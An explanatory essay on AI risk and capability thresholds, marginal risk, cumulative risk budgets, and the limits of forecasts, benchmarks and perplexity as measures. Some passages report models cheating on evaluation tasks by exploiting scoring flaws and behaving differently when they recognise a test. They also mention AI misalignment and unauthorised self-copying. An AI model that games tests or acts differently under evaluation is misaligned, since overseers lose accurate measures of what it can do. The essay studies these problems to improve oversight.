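A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. They don't give values for X and Y, but other industries have set numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators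 consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires a response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets one for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

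A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get past its safeguards and how well prepared society is. A model well above the threshold may be fairly safe if only a few vetted scientists can use it.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk or in other ways. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, three companies had published frameworks, and all three had chosen capabilities. They mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that harm was.

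### Estimating the risk directly

Some researchers want developers to estimate the probability of harm. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes down an estimate, but a written one lets other people dispute it. Estimates put different dangers on one scale, so a company can tell whether it is spending too much on preventing cyberattacks and too little on biological weapons. Probabilities for several models can also be combined to estimate their cumulative risk, which can't be done by adding up the models' scores on a chemistry test.

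In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) borrow their method from industries such as nuclear power. The assessor starts from what a system can do and know, traces the ways this could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues (2025) break a scenario into steps and ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each step.

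The invented example below follows the same approach. Criminal groups try to break into a power company and cause a long blackout.

| Quantity | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of getting into the company's network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then causing a long blackout | 10% | 10% |
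| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.2% | 0.45% |
| Chance of at least one blackout in a year | 3.9% | 12.7% |

The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the three chances above it. Without the model there are 20 attempts a year, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰, or 3.9%. With the model there are 30 attempts, each more likely to succeed, so the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0045)³⁰, or 12.7%. The model therefore adds nearly 9 percentage points, which can be compared with a risk threshold.

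The experts will disagree. If the chance of causing a blackout from the control systems is 30% instead of 10%, both with and without the model, the model adds about 22 percentage points. Researchers ask each expert for a range, then run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. This produces a range of possible answers, which may be wide.

A wide spread of estimates at least shows the uncertainty about the scenarios it covers. Scenarios that nobody has thought of are a worse problem, because they count as zero. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the criminals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk methods on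 frontier AI as still comparatively limited.

Developers make forecasts, but often in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It describes severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

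Readers have to guess what the words mean to combine these claims. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would work, there is a 2% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail. If the words mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%. A limit of 0.5% would allow only the 0.2% risk.

### Ruling some things out in advance

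Supporters of prohibitions think governments shouldn't wait for better estimates. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. It left the list to governments, but its organisers suggested bans on such things as giving AI systems control over nuclear weapons, or letting them copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

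The case for a ban is strongest where hardly anyone would accept the harm, whatever the benefit. A government that bans AI control of nuclear launches doesn't have to work out the yearly probability of an accidental war, and a company can't use an optimistic estimate to get around the ban. An international ban would also bind every developer at once, so a careful company that obeyed it would not be at a disadvantage against a careless one. Because the permitted amount is zero, governments have nothing to divide up, unlike the users of the stream, who disagreed over how to share the last of the water.

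A prohibition needs a clear boundary, and many AI dangers don't have one. Programmers already use AI tools to write code for the next generation of AI tools, so a ban on AI self-improvement would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. Prohibitions also do little about cumulative risk, because a hundred models can each fall just short of a red line without breaking the rule, however much risk they create together.

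### Using one kind of threshold to set the other

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Researchers then model how harm could occur and work out how capable an AI model would have to be for the risk to exceed that amount. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company tests its models against in daily practice.

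Suppose the power company's regulator will accept an AI model that adds up to 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout. Experts estimate that a model that solves 40% of the problems in a hacking test would add 2 points, one that solves 60% would add 5, and one that solves 80% would add 9. The capability threshold is therefore 60%. Before releasing a model that scores 70%, a company must add safeguards that would bring the increase down to 5 points or less. In the grizzly bear case, a habitat goal similarly became a limit on road density.

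This is useful in practice because a test score is much less uncertain than a probability of catastrophe. The company also has to decide what it will tolerate before it has a finished model to sell, much as Nelson wanted for environmental limits. The company can still produce a low risk estimate and so a generous capability threshold, but outsiders can examine that step.

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are too unreliable. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep that threshold, either because the capability is very useful or because the company distrusts the estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it leaves the company with about as much discretion as the US official who reads a forecast and approves the project.

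Choosing an acceptable level of risk is no easier for AI than for acid rain. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A company could cite a precedent for almost any limit in that range, so Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to choose it.

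### What the current texts require

The main texts now in force are Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They have a similar structure, in which a trigger requires the developer to make a case for safety and somebody then judges whether it is good enough.

| Text | What triggers a response | Test for going ahead | Who applies the test |
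|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities relevant to weapons, sabotage by the AI itself, or automated research | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability | Whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Company leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level | An internal governance body |
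| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Whether the risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |

Anthropic has moved furthest towards forecasting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt at each threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them all if its competitors don't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

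Anthropic dropped its earlier, broader promise to pause but still has some conditional limits. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

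"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. The threshold is met whether Anthropic has observed the doubling or only expects it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other the direction of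 the company's research. Triggering the threshold on a forecast gives earlier warning than waiting for the event, but makes the date depend on Anthropic's expectations. A few days before the announcement, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

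OpenAI words its commitment more firmly. It undertakes not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and still released the model. This is how a trigger normally works, whereas a binding limit on that ability would have prevented the release.

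An internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership on which safeguards are strong enough. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, but the company's practice has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of slowing down to meet its own standards.

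The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also calls for safety case reviews before the public launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. These tests serve the same purpose as the cautionary tier in Alberta's acid-rain rules.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a binding limit. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations and may define catastrophic risk differently from its *Preparedness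 Framework*.

Unlike other frameworks, the Code is backed by law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the signatory still writes the first version of the criteria, as if each developer at the lake proposed its own phosphorus limit and an inspector could reject any that looked too high.

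All four texts rely on forecasts for the key decision of whether safeguards are sufficient. None sets a maximum for the combined risk from all developers. The Code requires a judgement about one model's overall risk as well as each separate risk, and Anthropic's reports cover several of its own models together, but neither combines risks across companies.

### Harm that builds up without a single catastrophe

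Most of the thresholds describe a dramatic event, such as an attack with a biological weapon. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that AI could also lead to disaster more gradually. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", lesser harms such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and lost livelihoods together weaken society until it can't absorb a shock, perhaps a fairly ordinary one, that it would once have survived. Examining only that shock would miss most of the cause, just as examining only the last housing estate built by the lake would not explain why the water quality declined.

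If she is right, separate thresholds for each catastrophic ability would leave a large gap. A model that makes fraud slightly easier or spreads convincing lies doesn't reach a threshold for destroying a power grid. But people who have lost trust in their banks and their news may cope badly when the power fails.

A serious objection is that societies also recover. Banks improve their checks after a wave of fraud, people learn to doubt fake videos, and legislators pass new laws. People have adapted to disruptive technologies before, though often after a good deal of harm. As with environmental damage, the harms accumulate only if they outpace recovery, and Kasirzadeh assumes in the scenario that they do.

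One objection is that some of these harms damage society's ability to recover. Voters who can't agree on what happened will struggle to pass a useful law. AI may also change faster than earlier technologies did. Neither point proves that collapse is likely, and the hypothesis is hard to turn into a limit because there is no common unit for measuring fraud and lost trust. But it supports monitoring society as well as models, just as the Council on Environmental Quality recommended starting an assessment with the affected trout rather than the power plant.

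### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Koessler and colleagues think that marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, because a developer should not be held responsible for hackers who were already active. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

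As with the caribou, much depends on whether the baseline moves. For its High level in biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons relative to a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, a model does not look safer when a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

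Anthropic also allows itself a moving baseline when deciding whether to go ahead. It may argue that its own models pose relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Under a related provision in its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first establish that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change.

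Such a comparison makes sense when everyone can already download a model that explains how to build a weapon, because withholding a similar model then protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. But the word "unavoidably" creates a problem, because each company can treat its competitors' releases as unavoidable. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and either model alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each company reasons that the other would go ahead even if it held back, so both report a marginal risk of zero. Both then release their models, and neither company's assessment includes the 0.2 points. Koessler and colleagues warn of this, describing companies that behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

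If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, its chief executive, its board and an independent trust must all approve the Risk Report. The company must also explain how its models compare with those of competitors, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These precautions should make the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, and they give outsiders statements to quote. However, the policy does not prevent total risk from rising.

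Anthropic's defence is that no single company can keep the total down. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it says, the least careful would set the pace of development. A single developer at the lake would be in the same position. This is the usual argument for a common limit that someone else enforces, and Anthropic says that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate.

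### A budget for releases

Without a limit on total risk, releases that are each permitted can add up to a large risk. Suppose each new model independently adds a 0.2% chance of catastrophe over its lifetime, and the law forbids any release that adds more than 0.5%. Every model passes, but the chance that at least one of *n* models causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

| Models released | Total chance if the risks are independent | Total chance if half of each model's risk is shared |
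|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 40 | 7.7% | 4.0% |

After 40 releases, the total risk is 7.7%, more than fifteen times the limit for any single release, even though every release complied with the rule. If the law instead capped total risk at 1%, five models could be released, for a combined risk just under 1%, but a sixth could not. For all 40 to fit under the cap, each could have a risk of only about 0.025%.

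The last column treats the models' risks as only partly independent. Suppose half of each model's risk comes from a danger that any one model could create, such as a weapon design that every model would reveal. The first release creates that danger, and each later release adds only the other half of its risk. Forty models then give a total risk of 4%, and nine models fit within the budget. The risks could also reinforce each other, for instance if AI agents from different companies learned to cooperate in an attack, and the total would then be higher than the table shows.

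Marginal risk is a good unit for such a budget. For each new model, the administrator would count only the risk it added to that of the models already released, so similar models would not be counted twice for the same danger. In the example of the two companies, the administrator would count 0.2% for the first to release and nothing for the second, so the 0.2% would no longer go unrecorded. Marginal risk causes problems only when companies compare each increase with a limit and nobody tracks the total.

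Regulators have combined risk limits before, though on a smaller scale. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, so a launch company could accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas. But the limit still applied to each launch separately, so the yearly risk could grow with the number of launches. Similarly, the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours allows more failures per year as flying increases. An industry that flies 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure every 20 years, and one that flies 100 million hours would expect one every ten. People may accept this for aircraft accidents, but it is harder to accept for a catastrophe from which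 the world might not recover.

A budget would also have to account for models that reduce risk. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If a sixth model would help power companies find and repair flaws in their systems, refusing it could leave people less safe. The administrator might give such a model credit, but the Dutch nitrogen programme shows the danger of counting a reduction before it has occurred. It would be safer to grant the credit only after the flaws had been repaired.

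As with the stream, the administrator would have to decide who gets the five places. First come, first served would be a particularly bad rule here because it would reward companies for rushing, and equal shares might give a place to a company with nothing worth releasing. The administrator would also have to decide whether withdrawing an old model frees up a place. That could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

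Developers would also have reason to argue over the estimates. A developer that persuaded the administrator to estimate each model's risk at 0.05% instead of 0.2% could fit 20 releases into the same budget. The administrator would therefore need access to every developer's models, a single method of estimating their risk, and the power to refuse a release.

A company could set a risk budget for its own models without waiting for others, which would at least require it to add up its own risks. But if five companies each allowed themselves a 1% risk, the combined risk could still reach 4.9%. An industry body could set a common method and publish a running total of the companies' risks, which would be useful even if the body couldn't stop any company from adding to it.

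The European Commission has more of the necessary powers than any company or industry body, since it can obtain information from all developers that sell in the EU and order them to withdraw a model. But the AI Act doesn't give it a total risk budget to enforce, so EU legislators would have to set one. Large countries outside the EU would have to adopt something similar, because a model offered only outside the EU could still contribute to a catastrophe inside it.

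Two recent proposals would give governments or shared standards a larger role. Amodei outlines US legislation that would include rules to pace the most advanced development and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set level. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce these requirements. It would limit how capable a model may be but not how many models may reach that level, so 40 companies could each release one.

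## Can AI risk forecasts and capability thresholds be checked?

AI risk forecasts and capability thresholds both depend on accurate measurements. Auditors of environmental forecasts could return to a mine and sample the water, but an auditor checking a forecast that an AI catastrophe is unlikely has nothing comparable to sample.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and 20 years pass without one. The chance of that happening is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, under the first estimate and 0.999²⁰, or 98%, under the second. The 20 years therefore favour the second estimate by only 1.2 to 1, although the two estimates differ tenfold. It would take roughly 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the second estimate by ten to one, and AI would not stay the same for that long. A catastrophe in the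 first year would favour the first estimate by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

At a 2025 workshop on AI thresholds held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, some participants said numerical risk limits were hard to set partly because there were few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it started discussing such limits. Nuclear engineers had few meltdowns to count, but they could count how often a pump or a valve failed and combine those rates.

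Some steps in an AI forecast can be tested in the same way. In the earlier blackout example, experts estimated that a model would raise a criminal group's chance of getting into a power company's network from 20% to 30%. Researchers could test that estimate on a mock network, with some teams using the model and others without it. But they couldn't run an experiment to find out how many more groups would try.

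### The record of forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to score, because they can often be checked within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 forecasting contest. The 169 participants were either specialists in a field such as AI or nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's questions had answers.

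Three of those questions concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | What it covers | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

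An outcome with a 25% probability should happen a quarter of the time, so none of these figures proves that a forecaster made a mistake. But AI did better than expected on all three tests. Three results are a small sample, particularly since the same general improvements in AI probably raised all the scores.

An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar outcome. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he collected forecasts of test scores between 2021 and 2023, and actual scores on tests such as MATH were at the far optimistic end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters made the largest errors, and they kept guessing too low in the second year, when the machine learning researchers improved. The review recommends regular contests on milestones six to 24 months away, with a published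 record of who was right.

This matters for thresholds because a developer that expects slow progress will not have safeguards ready in time. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can underestimate test scores and still overestimate the resulting harm, which also depends on criminals, defenders and luck. The contest also doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophe deserve more trust, because specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall across the 38 questions.

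### A trial with laboratory novices

Many forecasts of biological risk assume that AI can guide an untrained person through laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus.

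Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The result is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists within weeks, but only weak evidence that they gave no help. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the researchers would have expected about ten successes with AI and five without, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The trial also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be more dangerous to begin with.

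We can't learn much about newer models from the trial either. The novices finished in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time developers had released stronger models. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. A developer could cite the trial as reassurance about a model that none of the novices used, so any forecast that uses the result needs to include the trial's date. Repeating the trial with each important model would help, but it would be slow and expensive, and developers would have to make release decisions before the results came in.

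### When the tests run out

Testing a model against a capability threshold is quicker than running a trial with people, but a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one once most models score near the top. The newsletter Understanding AI gives MMLU as an example. The best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later.

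METR tries to avoid this by measuring ability in units of time. It records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours. The range was 5 to 66 hours, so a threshold set at 24 hours would fall well inside it.

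The range is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models. If only five tasks take a person more than 16 hours, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR must measure how long they take people, which can mean paying a specialist for several weeks' work.

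Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the work, which makes the estimates less reliable. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored the cheating.

For example, a model might attempt ten long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator discards the tasks it cheated on. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%, so the first method puts these tasks beyond the model's horizon and the other two put them within it. None of the three methods is obviously correct, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

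Even without cheating, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch gave the same models the same programming problems but varied the supporting software, which supplies a model with tools and manages its work. The choice of software changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In the earlier hacking example, with a threshold at 60%, a difference of 15 points could decide whether a company had to add safeguards. An outsider checking a developer's score needs to know the setup and should ideally try a better one, because criminals will also try to improve it.

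Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model that behaves well in a test might not do so in ordinary use. Repeating the test won't reveal the difference if the model recognises it every time. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable.

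### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

Developers can deal with poor measurements by acting before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this in biology in 2025 and again with its model Astra in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company said in August 2026 that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It stressed that this assessment was preliminary, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. In September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

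The rule changes who benefits from a bad test. Suppose again that the threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and that the true ability could be up to 10 points above or below the measured score.

| Margin of error | Score at which safeguards start if the developer waits for proof | Score at which they start if it acts when it can't rule the threshold out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% | 50% |
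| 20 points | 80% | 40% |

A vague test lets a developer keep working freely for longer if the rule is to wait for proof, but makes it add safeguards earlier if the rule is to act on doubt. The second rule therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. It is also similar to Nebraska's approach to groundwater, where an agency can impose restrictions while it investigates.

The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as ruling a threshold out. OpenAI decides this for its own models, and a company under commercial pressure could set a low standard of proof. If tests keep becoming uninformative, developers may also be unable to rule out any threshold for any new model, and they would have to treat all of them alike. Astra is a favourable case because the later assessment supported the early caution. A series of false alarms would be a harder test, since each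 would delay a model that turned out to be below the threshold.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, alongside its leaders' call for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI suggested measuring models by perplexity, which does not depend on any particular task. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models this way and base shared limits partly on perplexity.

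Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its product is a base model. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₙ) ÷ *N*)

Here P₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, P₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token after seeing the first, and so on to Pₙ for the last token. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln P over these tokens, so lower scores are better.

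The notes *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* give an example in which a model assigns three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.169. The perplexity is e to the power of 1.169, or 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

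The scores below come from OpenAI, except for one from Microsoft. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
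| Range where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki's best argument is that important abilities have appeared unexpectedly. He says it was not obvious beforehand that a score of 0.76 would bring major results in mathematics. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Ordinary capability tests cover only the abilities their designers thought of, but a limit on perplexity would also hold back unforeseen ones.

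The same argument shows that the limit would be hard to choose, because nobody can say whether 0.70 is safe without knowing what a model can do at that level. As with the lake, proof that every developer had respected the limit would not show that it was set at the right level.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Developers test their models on different texts. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mostly on medical papers would probably do badly on that sample, even if it were far better at answering questions about viruses. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to relying on one mixed body of text and built a test from 546 separate domains, such as particular websites or programming languages. A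 regulator worried about biological weapons would want a score on biology as well as code.

Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 25%. The first treats it as one token, so its log-perplexity is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, so its average log-perplexity per token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second model's score is half the first's. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

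Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called this a special case and suggested that other developers report bits per byte, which divides the model's total uncertainty by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. In the example, both models have 2 bits of uncertainty about a 12-letter word, so each scores 0.17 bits per byte. This measure allows comparison between models that use different tokens, but developers still have to agree on a text.

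Even OpenAI's own series of scores may not be consistent. Zvi mentions a concern that the company changed how it divides text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, without adjusting the older scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of test text is small.

### What perplexity misses

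Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. The most important of these is step-by-step reasoning before answering, which makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, according to Zvi, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. It might also encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages of training, where the limit would not apply.

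Mint's *Explained* reports another of Pachocki's reservations, that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some text is impossible to predict, so this floor is above zero. If the floor is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of its avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only an eighth. A regulator could not tell from the scores alone whether the next step was a small advance or a very large one.

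Zvi also questions whether better prediction caused the breakthrough in mathematics. OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the lower perplexity may have coincided with the breakthrough without causing it. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is sensible but brings back the difficulties of testing for particular abilities.

Outsiders can't currently verify the published scores. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, points out that they come from OpenAI's internal code. A shared limit would make verification more important, because a company approaching the limit would want a low score instead of the high one it wants for advertising. It could easily produce a low score, for example by testing an earlier version of the model.

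A neutral body could guard against this by keeping a secret collection of recent text and running the developer's base model on it. It would need access to the base model, which developers often keep private, and a way to confirm that the model it received was the real one. OpenAI's proposal would let developers pass the first limit once they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, the proposal does not specify how to measure this or who would verify it.

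### Compute as an alternative

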